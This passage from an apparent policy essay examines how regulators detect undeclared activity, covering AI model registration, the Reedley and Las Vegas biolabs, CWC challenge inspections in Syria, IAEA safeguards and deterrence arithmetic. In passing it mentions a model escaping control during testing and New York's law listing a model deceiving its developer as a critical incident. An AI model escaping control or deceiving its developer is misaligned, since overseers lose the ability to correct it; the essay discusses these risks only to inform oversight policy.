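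McKernon and colleagues cite several precedents, including banks' checks on new customers and E-Verify, the federal system that American employers use to confirm that new staff may work legally. E-Verify has a mixed record. Federal law does not require most employers to use it, and in 2009 the research company Westat estimated that it wrongly cleared about half of the unauthorised workers whose details employers entered, largely because those workers used other people's identities. An AI developer could similarly use an older model's registration number for a new one, unless customers could confirm which model they were using.

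A more basic difficulty is that customers would not know whether a model missing from the list was too small to require registration or its developer had failed to file. The duty to register applies only above certain thresholds, such as 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and customers cannot measure how a supplier trained its model. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee in their contracts either that the model is registered or that it does not qualify. This guarantee is another declaration by the same company, but it gives the customer grounds to sue if it is false. The guarantees would be more useful if customers also sent them to the registry, where officials could compare them with other records.

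The rule would have no effect on a model that its developer never sells. A company could train a very capable model and use it only to write software, conduct research or trade on financial markets. The model would have no customers to check the register, and under this proposal the company wouldn't have to register it before public deployment. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before deployment, for instance if it escapes control during testing or someone steals it. They think governments should eventually look at models during development, but prefer to start with deployment because early registration would burden developers and produce less reliable information.

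Fines, the second line of enforcement, could fail in the same case. A fine set as a percentage of turnover is small for a company with rich investors but no product, as Safe Superintelligence was in 2025. McKernon and colleagues suggest a fixed daily fine as an alternative, which would work better here if the law required such a company to register and officials knew about the model.

A deadline like the medical journals' could be a partial remedy. Before training starts, a developer often does not know whether the model will be good enough to sell. If customers could use only models registered before training, the developer would have to register every large run that might lead to a product, including those it later kept for itself. The first entry could contain little more than the planned training compute and a contact, with test results added before release. That would address much of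 the objection about burden and unreliable information. The rule could also require developers to name any larger model whose outputs were used to train a product, so that internal models used for distillation would appear in the register too.

A developer that planned from the start to keep its model private could still ignore all this. But it would need chips, and a cloud company could refuse to rent more than a certain quantity to unregistered developers, much as a laboratory refuses to ship plague to unregistered recipients. This would catch private models that a rule about customers cannot, but only if the developer rents its computing power. It would miss developers that already own large data centres, just as the 1997 transfer rule missed laboratories that already had plague in their freezers.

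## Discoveries by tip, accident and outside scrutiny

Some non-filers escape both record matching and gatekeepers. In four well-known American cases, the people who exposed undeclared pathogens or infections were a building inspector, a house cleaner, laboratory staff packing for a move and a campaigner with a records request.

### The Reedley warehouse

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, saw a garden hose sticking out of the wall of a warehouse. As far as the city knew, the building had been empty for over a decade. The hose violated the building code, so she knocked. Workers in white coats let her in, and she found freezers, laboratory equipment, about 1,000 mice and thousands of vials. Some vials were labeled in English or Mandarin, while others had only a code or no label. This account comes from *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*,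 a 2023 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

Harper told the county and the FBI. Local officials say the FBI closed its investigation about two months later because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the property. The city obtained an inspection warrant and went back in March 2023. The warehouse had no laboratory licence, and its operators had not registered with the state as producers of medical waste. They were therefore non-filers under California's rules, though not necessarily under federal ones.

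Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen who called himself David He and was wanted in Canada for contempt of court, was in charge. His company, Universal Meditech, sold COVID-19 and pregnancy tests and had previously operated in Fresno. In mid-2022 a customer suing the company over faulty tests carried out a court-ordered inspection there and found pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, in *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*. Zhu then moved the business to Reedley and changed its name.

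The Reedley site had therefore probably operated for no more than about six months before Harper found it. But handwritten labels suggested that Zhu had acquired some of the samples as early as 2009.

### The federal response

Local officials say that CDC staff refused to speak to them and hung up on them several times. The CDC sent a team in May 2023, after the local congressman, Jim Costa, intervened. The team read the labels and listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, tuberculosis, dengue, hepatitis B and C, and malaria.

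None of the agents on that list was a select agent, so Zhu did not have to register with FSAP to keep them, and his suppliers did not have to check for a registration. The CDC noted that American laboratories had supplied many of the pathogens, and the House Select Committee on the CCP found no sign that anyone had vetted the buyer.

The CDC tested nothing, even though city and county officials asked it to test at least a random sample and offered to pay. It still reported "no evidence of select agents or toxins", a conclusion that deserves little weight because thousands of vials had unclear, coded or missing labels. Some vials were labeled "COVID". The ordinary COVID virus is not a select agent, but the original SARS virus and certain laboratory-made hybrids are.

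A CDC official told Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, that the agency could not legally test a sample unless its label named a select agent. On that reading, anyone could evade the law by removing a label. The committee thought the official was wrong and pointed out that the CDC had tested unlabelled powder during the anthrax attacks. According to Newsweek, the CDC disputed the committee's report and said it had no authority to investigate or seize samples unilaterally. That may well be true, but it does not explain why the agency refused samples that local officials offered to send.

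In July 2023 a contractor began destroying the samples under a court order. Local officials reported finding a freezer labelled "Ebola" with sealed silver bags inside. One of them emailed the CDC on the afternoon of 6 July, but workers had destroyed the contents by the time the agency replied the next morning. The committee has written statements about the label but no photograph, and the CDC official did not remember seeing it. Ebola is a select agent, so a confirmed sample would have meant that Zhu had failed to make a filing required by federal law, but without a test it is unknown whether the bags contained Ebola.

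The local authorities had the clearest power to act but the least expertise. They spent $350,000 clearing the site under building and nuisance law, then had to fight a $30 million lawsuit over the destroyed materials, according to the Fresno Bee's *A biolab was found in Vegas* (2026). A court eventually dismissed the suit.

### The fraud conviction

In May 2026 a federal jury convicted Zhu on all 12 counts: nine of wire fraud or conspiracy to commit it, two of distributing adulterated and misbranded medical devices, and one of lying to the FDA about his identity. He had sold $3.8 million worth of Chinese COVID-19 tests as American-made, and customers testified that the tests did not work (Los Angeles Times, *Reedley biolab operator convicted*, 2026).

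None of the charges concerned the pathogens (Mid Valley Times, *Reedley biolab operator found guilty on 12 counts of fraud*, 2026), so the headline of KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) is misleading. That article, from late October, dates Zhu's motion for a new trial to 16 November and sentencing to 14 December. State officials went to remove the last test kits from the warehouse on 9 November, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

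Zhu's reason for keeping the pathogens is still disputed. The committee saw no clear purpose and pointed to more than $1.3 million in unexplained payments from Chinese banks. But it also said that the labelled pathogens, apart from Ebola, did not fit a weapons programme. Zhu's lawyer denies that he is a Chinese agent. After the verdict, prosecutors said that the FDA, the CDC and the FBI had traced the mice and pathogens to a failed attempt to make COVID-19 tests in Fresno, and that the mice and pathogens posed no risk to humans.

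The test-making explanation is plausible, since the company's older brochures also advertised tests for malaria and hepatitis. But it is unclear how anyone could establish that untested vials posed no risk.

### The Las Vegas house

On 31 January 2026 police and the FBI searched a house in Las Vegas after a tip. KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty* says it came from someone who worked there. *From Reedley to Las Vegas* (Honeyman, Moa and colleagues, 2026) identifies this person as a cleaner who entered the garage in April 2025, found freezers and laboratory equipment, and fell ill five days later. Others reportedly became ill too, and at least one went to hospital. No diagnosis is public, so the link between the garage and the illnesses remains an allegation.

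Zhu had been in custody since 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* (2026), a company registered under his alias owned the house, he had offered it as collateral for bail, and he had called the house about 400 times in the past year. Zhu's lawyer says he was not involved in any laboratory there. Police arrested the property manager on weapons charges and accused him of improperly disposing of hazardous waste.

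Investigators removed more than 1,000 samples, and the Las Vegas sheriff said the material was consistent with what Harper had found in Reedley. If so, the test-making explanation may also apply to the house, although the finding prosecutors described was about the company's work in Fresno. In March 2026 the FBI said that many samples had degraded in poor storage, which limited its ability to identify them definitively (Howell, 2026, *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*).

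No authority has publicly confirmed a select agent at either place. In Reedley nobody can now do so, because the samples no longer exist.

The house could have been found without a tip. Zieba said that anyone searching records on Google could have connected it to Reedley, and Honeyman and colleagues say that the address was allegedly known in 2023. Matching the records would have been simple, since it required looking up only one name in a public register of property owners.

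The city of Fresno and Fresno County have since passed ordinances on private laboratories. A federal bill to improve the detection of illegal laboratories stalled in committee in 2024, and the reintroduced version had not left committee by May 2026. Howell wants Congress to pass it and also suggests extending identification and reporting requirements to buyers of dangerous pathogens that are not select agents, which would close the gap Zhu used.

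### Smallpox in a cold room

On 1 July 2014, FDA scientists packing up a laboratory on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found boxes of old vials in a cold-storage room. Six vials were labelled "variola", the virus that causes smallpox. They appeared to date from the 1950s. CDC tests found smallpox DNA in all six, and virus from two grew in culture.

By international agreement, only two laboratories may keep smallpox virus, one at the CDC in Atlanta and one in Russia. The virus is also a select agent, so the government had full power to act, and the CDC took the vials away within a week of their discovery. They had been there for about 60 years, and for more than a decade of that time American law had required holders to declare them.

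Nobody seems to have hidden the vials. The scientists who stored them had presumably retired or died, and their successors did not know what was in the boxes. A threat of prosecution would have achieved little, but an order to open and list every box in every cold room might have uncovered them. In January 2024 the health department published a proposal in the Federal Register to revise the select agent rules. It included a part on the discovery of select agents, so officials evidently thought unexpected finds needed a procedure.

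### Unreported infections at Texas A&M

Texas A&M University had registered its laboratories with FSAP but failed to report an infection in one of them. In February 2006 a researcher caught brucellosis after cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to airborne *Brucella* bacteria, which were then select agents. The rules required the university to report the infection to the CDC immediately.

Edward Hammond ran the Sunshine Project, a small group in Austin that campaigned against biological weapons. He used the Texas public records law to ask the university for its safety records. The university reported the infection in April 2007, 14 months late. In June Hammond published more records showing that three workers had tested positive for exposure to another select agent, the bacterium that causes Q fever. The CDC suspended the university's select agent research that summer, and the university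 later paid a settlement.

Hammond had no right to enter the laboratory, but Texas A&M had to answer his request because it was a public university. A private company would have had no such duty. Outside researchers also use public registry data to track overdue clinical trial results.

### How far the known cases can be trusted

The table adds Dugway, the Army site that shipped live anthrax by mistake, because its discovery also came from outside.

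| Source of discovery | Case | Time unnoticed | Federal power under the select agent rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building code check | Reedley, 2022 | About six months at the site; some samples perhaps since 2009 | Unclear, because nobody tested the vials |
| Tip from a worker | Las Vegas, 2026 | At least nine months | Unclear, because many samples had degraded |
| Clearing out a storeroom | NIH campus, 2014 | About 60 years | Yes |
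| Public records request | Texas A&M, 2007 | 14 months | Yes |
| Test by a recipient | Dugway, 2015 | Up to 12 years | Yes |

These five cases were chosen because someone found them by chance, so they cannot show how often official inspections succeed. They are also a biased sample of undeclared activity, because careless people are easier to notice. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Arrest Made in Central California Bio-Lab Investigation* (2023), the prosecutor said the disarray at Reedley attracted the publicity Zhu had been trying to avoid. A tidy laboratory with legal wiring and no smell might still be operating undetected.

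Known cases can heavily over-represent careless operators. Suppose there are 20 secret laboratories, 10 careless and 10 careful, and that each year outsiders have a 30 per cent chance of discovering a given careless one and a 2 per cent chance of discovering a given careful one. After five years, they would have found an average of 10 × (1 − 0.7^5) = 8.3 careless laboratories and 10 × (1 − 0.98^5) = 1.0 careful ones. About nine in ten known cases would involve careless operators, but 84 per cent of the laboratories still hidden would be careful, so a detection system designed around the known cases would target the wrong operators.

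The total number of cases also can't be inferred from the known ones. Honeyman and colleagues repeat a claim that the United States could have more than 500 similar laboratories, but their source is a post on X.

### Whistleblowers and public reports under the AI laws

An undeclared training run gives off no smell, and the data centre would look normal to a city code officer, so the most likely person to reveal the run is someone who works there. But employees of AI companies have had reason to keep quiet. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose vested equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the condition.

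California's SB 53 protects employees of AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, or use contracts to stop them. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

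If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

This definition probably excludes an engineer who buys chips or runs training jobs, though that engineer may be the first to know about a model the company has not declared. California's general labour law does protect any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government, but it does not protect an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law.

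New York's final act has no whistleblower protections, as Davis Polk notes, but section 740 of the state's Labor Law partly fills this gap. It already protects employees, former employees and contractors who report their employer to a public body if they reasonably believe that the employer is breaking the law or creating a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must usually try to notify the employer first, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger or likely destruction of evidence. Section 740 is broader than SB 53's protections in one respect, because it is not limited to safety staff. But it is a New York law, and many of the leading developers' employees work in California.

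New York and California handle reports from the public in nearly the same way. New York lets anyone report a critical safety incident to the Department of Financial Services, which can choose whether to review it. California requires its Office of Emergency Services to provide a similar channel, and that office also has discretion over public reports.

Neither channel suits a report about a non-filer. New York defines a critical safety incident as theft of or tampering with a model's weights (its trained parameters) that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Training a large model without registering it is not on that list. Someone who knew about it could still write to the department or the attorney general, but the act does not guarantee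 that anyone would follow up.

European law suits this purpose better. The Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, including failure to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk. The directive also protects people who report on another organisation they deal with through their work, so a technician at a cloud company could report a customer's undeclared training run. New York's section 740 would probably not protect that technician, because it covers only the practices of their own employer.

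## Inspecting undeclared sites: challenge inspections and Syria

A tip about an undeclared site is of little use unless someone can inspect the site. The city of Reedley obtained a warrant, but no court can issue one against a foreign government. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) instead lets one member state request a challenge inspection of another, which is a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not.

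### From the request to the report

The rules are in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. Suppose a government has satellite photographs suggesting that a neighbour makes sarin in an undeclared warehouse. It should first ask the neighbour for an explanation "whenever possible", and the neighbour must answer within 10 days. It can also send its questions through the OPCW's Executive Council, which may appoint experts to examine the evidence. But it can request an inspection at once, without taking either step.

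Wasil and colleagues say the OPCW can send inspectors to any member state to look for banned production. However, a member has to request a challenge inspection first. Fernando Arias, then the director-general, similarly told members in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that his staff "cannot initiate any investigation" into alleged chemical attacks.

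The Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accusing and accused states cannot vote. If both are on the council, nine abstentions among the other 39 members are enough for the inspection to go ahead.

*Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the following deadlines for an undeclared site.

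| Hours after the team lands | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before landing | The OPCW tells the government which site it will inspect |
| 12 | The government starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The government accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 | The team reaches the perimeter and starts monitoring the exits |
| 108 | The team gets access to the site |
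| 192 | The inspection ends, if access began at hour 108 and the government does not agree to an extension |

The government can propose a larger perimeter than the one requested, but it cannot leave out any of the requested area. If the two sides still disagree after inspectors have been at the site for 72 hours, the government's proposed perimeter becomes final.

A dishonest government therefore has at least a day, from the notice until 12 hours after the team lands, when nobody has to record what leaves the site. It may have five days before the inspectors go inside. Once they reach the perimeter, they can check departing lorries, but not people or private cars. A government could probably move several tonnes of chemicals in that time. Removing every trace would be harder, and the inspectors are allowed to take air, soil and wipe samples around the perimeter as soon as they arrive.

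Inside, the two sides negotiate over what the team may see, under rules known as managed access. The government may cover equipment, log off computers and remove sensitive papers. It may limit laboratory analysis to whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present. It may let the inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose. If a base has 40 buildings and the team may enter ten, it has a one in four chance of picking the building that holds the evidence, unless it already knows where to look. The government must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden does not violate the treaty.

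Part X also lets a government take account of its constitution's limits on searches, and the United States has done so. When the Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it required a criminal search warrant for any challenge inspection that the site's owner refuses. Such a warrant requires probable cause, so officials would already need much of the evidence that the inspection was supposed to find. A 1998 law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

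The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its office and a final one within 30 days of the inspection. The report covers what the inspectors found and how far the government cooperated, so it records a refusal to open a building even if the inspectors never learn what was inside. The Executive Council then decides whether the inspected state broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. If the Council finds abuse, the requesting state may have to pay some of the cost.

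### Why no member has requested one

No member has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, although members have often accused each other of violations. In November 2018, for example, the United States said it had long been concerned that Iran had an undeclared chemical weapons programme.

One explanation is that requesting a challenge inspection is politically risky. The accusing government has to make a formal charge, disclose some of its intelligence and expose its own military bases to a retaliatory request. This may explain why governments have not requested inspections in disputes with friendly or powerful countries. The explanation fits Syria less well, because the United States, Britain and France openly accused it of chemical attacks and bombed it in April 2018.

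Fear of a false alarm is a better explanation in that case. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a rival has a secret plant, and that an inspection would find proof half the time if the plant existed. There is a 40 per cent chance that the plant exists and the inspectors miss it, and a 20 per cent chance that there is no plant, so the inspection would find nothing 60 per cent of the time. After a clean report, the probability that the plant exists would still be 40/60, or 67 per cent, but the rival could cite the report in its defence.

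Governments can also raise doubts privately, which lets a state that has made an honest mistake correct its declaration without a public row. But clarification depends on the other state being willing to provide it. In October 2021, 45 countries used Article IX to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a Novichok agent, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

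The OPCW's 2013 decision on Syria's disarmament already provided for inspections of any site that a member state identified as part of the weapons programme, unless the director-general thought the inspection unwarranted, so a challenge inspection would have added little legal power. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, described such a request as "uncharted territory", and governments are probably more reluctant to be the first to make one because the procedure has gone unused for so long.

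The threat of a challenge inspection may also have deterred some secret programmes. There is no good way to test this, because a programme that was never started leaves no evidence.

### Syria's declaration

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed more than 1,000 people. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the CWC within weeks.

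The government of Bashar al-Assad declared 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites (al-bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader for chemical weapons talks*) and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals (Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). Ships took the banned chemicals out of the country in 2014 for destruction abroad, and the OPCW later confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. The OPCW's confirmation covered only what Syria had declared, though some people on social media concluded that Syria no longer had chemical weapons.

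In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to find out what was missing from Syria's declaration. The team interviewed officials, read whatever documents they would provide, took samples and compared the results with the declaration. Each serious gap or contradiction became an "outstanding issue", and the list eventually reached 26. In 2018, for instance, inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at laboratories in Barzah, near Damascus, which Syria never adequately explained.

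In 2016 the then director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, complained that many of Syria's answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible" and that some contradicted what Syria had said before. By 2021 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times and 20 issues were still open, according to al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). One of these issues concerned al-Nasiriyah 1, an underground site that Syria had already declared, so the team was questioning whether some entries were correct as well as whether the list was complete.

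Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* reported in June 2025 that Syria had amended its declaration 20 times under Assad. Nineteen of the 26 issues were still open that month. Some of the original omissions may have been accidental, since officials had to describe a secret programme within weeks during a civil war, but accidents do not explain well why Syria's account kept changing for ten years.

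### What the OPCW could prove while Assad was in power

The OPCW could show quite early that the first declaration was incomplete, because Syria admitted this each time it amended the declaration to add a site or a chemical. By 2020 the OPCW also had good evidence that the government still had sarin after 2014. Its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah twice in March 2017. Syria must therefore have kept some of its stock or made more.

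Inspectors could not prove which of these was true, or say how much sarin was left and where. Chemists can identify the agent from bomb crater samples and sometimes link it to a country's production method, but they cannot tell from the samples where the remaining weapons are stored. In July 2020 the OPCW's members ordered Syria to declare within 90 days where it had made and stored the weapons used in the Ltamenah attacks. Syria declared nothing, and the next year it lost its vote in the organisation.

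Russia said for years that OPCW staff were prolonging the matter for political reasons. As late as March 2026, its delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW was searching for weapons the former government had "supposedly concealed", according to the United Nations' *Over 100 Additional Sites May Be Linked to Syria's Chemical-Weapons Programme*. Two months later, inspectors found some of the concealed weapons.

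### The finds after the change of government

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. The OPCW had information about more than 100 possible weapons sites besides the 26 locations that Syria had declared by then. Teams began visiting them in March 2025.

Progress was slow at first, despite the cooperation. By January 2026 the OPCW had made eight deployments to 23 sites, and only about two appeared to be sites that Syria should have declared (United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*). Mines and unexploded bombs made many places dangerous, and Israel had bombed suspected weapons sites after Assad fell. Lennie Phillips, a former leader of the OPCW's fact-finding team in Syria, told the Security Council that the new government had no institutional knowledge of the old programme and that former officials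 were unlikely to give accurate information.

The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that the teams took samples from rotting, buried barrels in August 2025 and found a chemical warfare agent. Further samples in January 2026 revealed a second agent. The government also handed over dozens of boxes of documents.

Evidence can be lost even when a government cooperates, especially just after a civil war. Syrian officials reported 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo, but the cylinders were gone when inspectors visited in late January 2026. The inspectors saw pieces at a scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders. The Syrian army opened an investigation.

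In May 2026 a team found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets at several undeclared locations in northern coastal and central Syria, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of records. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said there were more than 70 bombs and rockets, as well as ingredients for sarin (Hit 96.7, *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*). The bombs matched the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the rockets matched those fired at Ghouta (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, 2026).

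Syria amended its declaration in June to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and two sites, at Al-Qutayfah and Homs, where it was storing the new finds. In August inspectors confirmed that the stock matched the new declaration and watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council on 3 September (United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026)). This was the first destruction of Syrian chemical munitions that the OPCW had verified since 2014.

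The 42 bombs were empty, so destroying them does not account for any missing nerve agent. The treaty places them in category three, which Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) describes as unfilled munitions and other equipment for releasing chemical weapons. In its May report, the OPCW still listed 19 open issues, which it said involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared.

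The search has continued. The OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told its annual conference that in early November a team had identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026)). Syria says it has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. Even Katoub does not expect the work to produce a completely accurate declaration, he told Flatoff (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026)).

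Nanar Hawach of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told Arab News that a change of government had exposed these weapons after a decade of sanctions and strikes failed to do so. This seems right about the weapons themselves, but the assessment team's ten years of work under Assad gave inspectors a list of questions and suspect sites to start from when the country opened up.

A challenge inspection under Assad might well have missed the weapons. By May 2026 the OPCW had visited more than 20 locations, and at least four of them, or roughly one in five, seemed to be places that Syria should have declared. At that rate, a government that picked three suspect sites would have had a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^3) of including at least one that Syria should have declared. The inspectors might then have found it empty, because Assad's officials would have had up to five days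 to clear it. The true odds could have been lower, because the OPCW chose the most promising sites first, or higher, because some of the sites it visited may have lost their evidence in the war.

### Nuclear safeguards after Iraq

Nuclear inspectors were similarly surprised in Iraq. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found the accounts in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly working on several methods of enriching uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had been visiting. Its inspectors had gone to the rooms where Iraq kept the declared material and had no routine right to inspect the rest of the site.

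The UN Security Council gave inspectors unusually strong powers in Iraq after the war. A separate UN commission, UNSCOM, dealt with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles. It sometimes had good intelligence, and the government was under military pressure. Iraq's disclosures grew from three pages to more than ten thousand. But UNSCOM could never guarantee that they were complete, according to *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* (2021).

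In 1997, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol for other countries. This optional agreement expands what a state declares and where inspectors may go. A state that accepts it also declares uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, workshops that make parts for centrifuges, and every building on a nuclear site. The IAEA can ask for access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site where its inspectors are already working.

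The protocol also gives the IAEA a narrower right of access to places the state has not declared. The IAEA may name any location and ask to take environmental samples there. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and a laboratory checks the cloths for microscopic uranium particles. Enrichment leaves these particles on walls and floors, where they can survive a lot of cleaning. A state that can't provide access must try to satisfy the IAEA at a nearby location or by other means.

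These samples can reveal undeclared material after someone has moved it. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. IAEA inspectors took samples there in February 2019, after the containers had gone, and found processed uranium. IAEA (2023) repeated the board's demand that Iran explain the uranium particles at three undeclared locations and give the current location of the material or contaminated equipment. The samples proved that Iran's declaration was incomplete, but inspectors could not use them to fill in what was missing. The OPCW was in the same situation in Syria before 2024.

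The biggest difference from the CWC is that the IAEA's own staff can start the process. Requests for access under the protocol are a normal part of the agency's work, so no government has to make an accusation and face the political consequences. The IAEA makes more than a hundred such visits a year, while the CWC has had no challenge inspections in 29 years. Most of the IAEA's visits are to places that states have declared under the protocol's wider rules, which makes them more like routine inspections and limits the comparison.

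The protocol's weakness is that states can refuse it or stop applying it. Egypt has never accepted it, and Iran, which had applied it voluntarily, stopped in February 2021. The protocol also sets no deadline for settling disputes over access. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran added a 24-day deadline, but only for Iran.

### AI developers that have filed nothing

No AI law has a procedure like a challenge inspection. The EU AI Act comes closest, because the European Commission can demand documents from any provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, whether or not the provider has notified the Commission. If officials suspected that a company had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP without notifying them, they could ask for the training records, then for access to the model, and fine the company if it refused. Like the IAEA, the Commission can start this process itself,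 without an accusation from a member state.

But the Commission has to know which company to ask. The rules also apply mainly to models on the EU market, so they may not cover a developer that trains a model outside the EU and keeps it for private research.

European product safety law lets national market surveillance authorities enter business premises and make unannounced inspections, and the AI Act extends that law to AI systems. An official could use it to examine, for example, a medical AI product that a company was selling without the required checks. It would be an awkward basis for searching a data centre for an undeclared model, because the law is about products that companies put on the market.

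China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to cooperate with official inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. A provider that skipped the required filing would still have to comply. However, the rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude in-house research and development, where an undeclared model would most likely be.

In the United States, the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that allowed officials to inspect a company's premises as well as its records. But the Commerce Department's proposed rule covered only reports and follow-up questions, and the department never finished it.

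The laws in California, New York and Illinois do not expressly allow officials to enter the premises of a developer that has not filed. Police would also struggle to get a criminal search warrant, because failing to file is a civil violation. In New York, an official who suspected an unregistered developer would have to persuade the attorney general to subpoena its records, and the company could contest the subpoena in court. City inspectors may be able to enter the data centre to check the wiring, as Harper entered the Reedley warehouse because of a garden hose, but they would have no authority to ask what the chips were training.

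## Penalties and the arithmetic of deterrence

Officials who have no right to enter an undeclared site depend on its owner choosing to file. A purely self-interested owner files if

c < p × F,

where c is the cost of declaring, p is the chance that officials catch an owner who stays silent, and F is the penalty they then impose. Suppose filing costs a company $50,000. If officials catch one non-filer in ten, the penalty has to exceed $500,000. If they catch one in a hundred, it has to exceed $5 million.

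The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that raising a fine costs the state almost nothing, while raising the chance of detection means paying more inspectors. On this reasoning, the cheapest policy is a huge fine and very few inspectors. But a fine can't take more than the violator owns, and courts are reluctant to ruin a company over a missing form. The severity of a punishment also seems to deter people much less than the certainty of being caught, according to Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on crime, though most of that research concerns individuals rather than companies.

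The cost of declaring can be much larger than the cost of the paperwork. A university with a plague strain also has to pay for locks, training and staff time. If Jia Bei Zhu had told the state of California the truth about his unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, he would probably have had to close it. A government that declared secret chemical weapons would have to give them up. Those with the most to hide therefore tend to have a high c and a low p.

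### A discount for people who report themselves

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School concluded in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that an authority should charge people who report their own violations slightly less than the expected fine for staying silent. This encourages people to report and leaves the deterrent almost unchanged.

Suppose a violation carries a $1 million fine and officials catch 10 per cent of violators. The expected fine is

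p × F = 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000,

so a company breaks the rule only if it gains more than $100,000 by doing so. Now let anyone who reports first pay a smaller charge, r, of $99,000. A company that has already broken the rule can pay $99,000 for certain or face an average of $100,000, so it reports. A company that is still deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay $99,000 instead of $100,000. The discount changes the decision only for companies that would gain between $99,000 and $100,000, and the authority can narrow that band further by moving r closer to $100,000.

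The authority also saves work. Suppose it supervises 1,000 companies, 200 of which have broken the rule, and audits 100 at random. On average it catches 20 violators and collects $20 million. With the discount, all 200 report and pay $19.8 million in total. The authority then has to audit only 80 of the remaining 800 companies to keep the chance of detection at 10 per cent. It has to carry out those audits even if it finds no violators, because the 200 reported only for fear of being audited.

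The discount must be greater than 1 − p, which is 90 per cent in this example. A half-price offer would fail because $500,000 for certain is five times the expected fine. Companies that dislike risk would pay somewhat more for certainty. But a confession may also bring lawsuits, bad press and closer inspection, which a company will count as part of r.

An authority rarely knows p for undeclared activity, so it cannot calculate the right charge. It could start with a low one and see how many people come forward.

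### Amnesties and late filing

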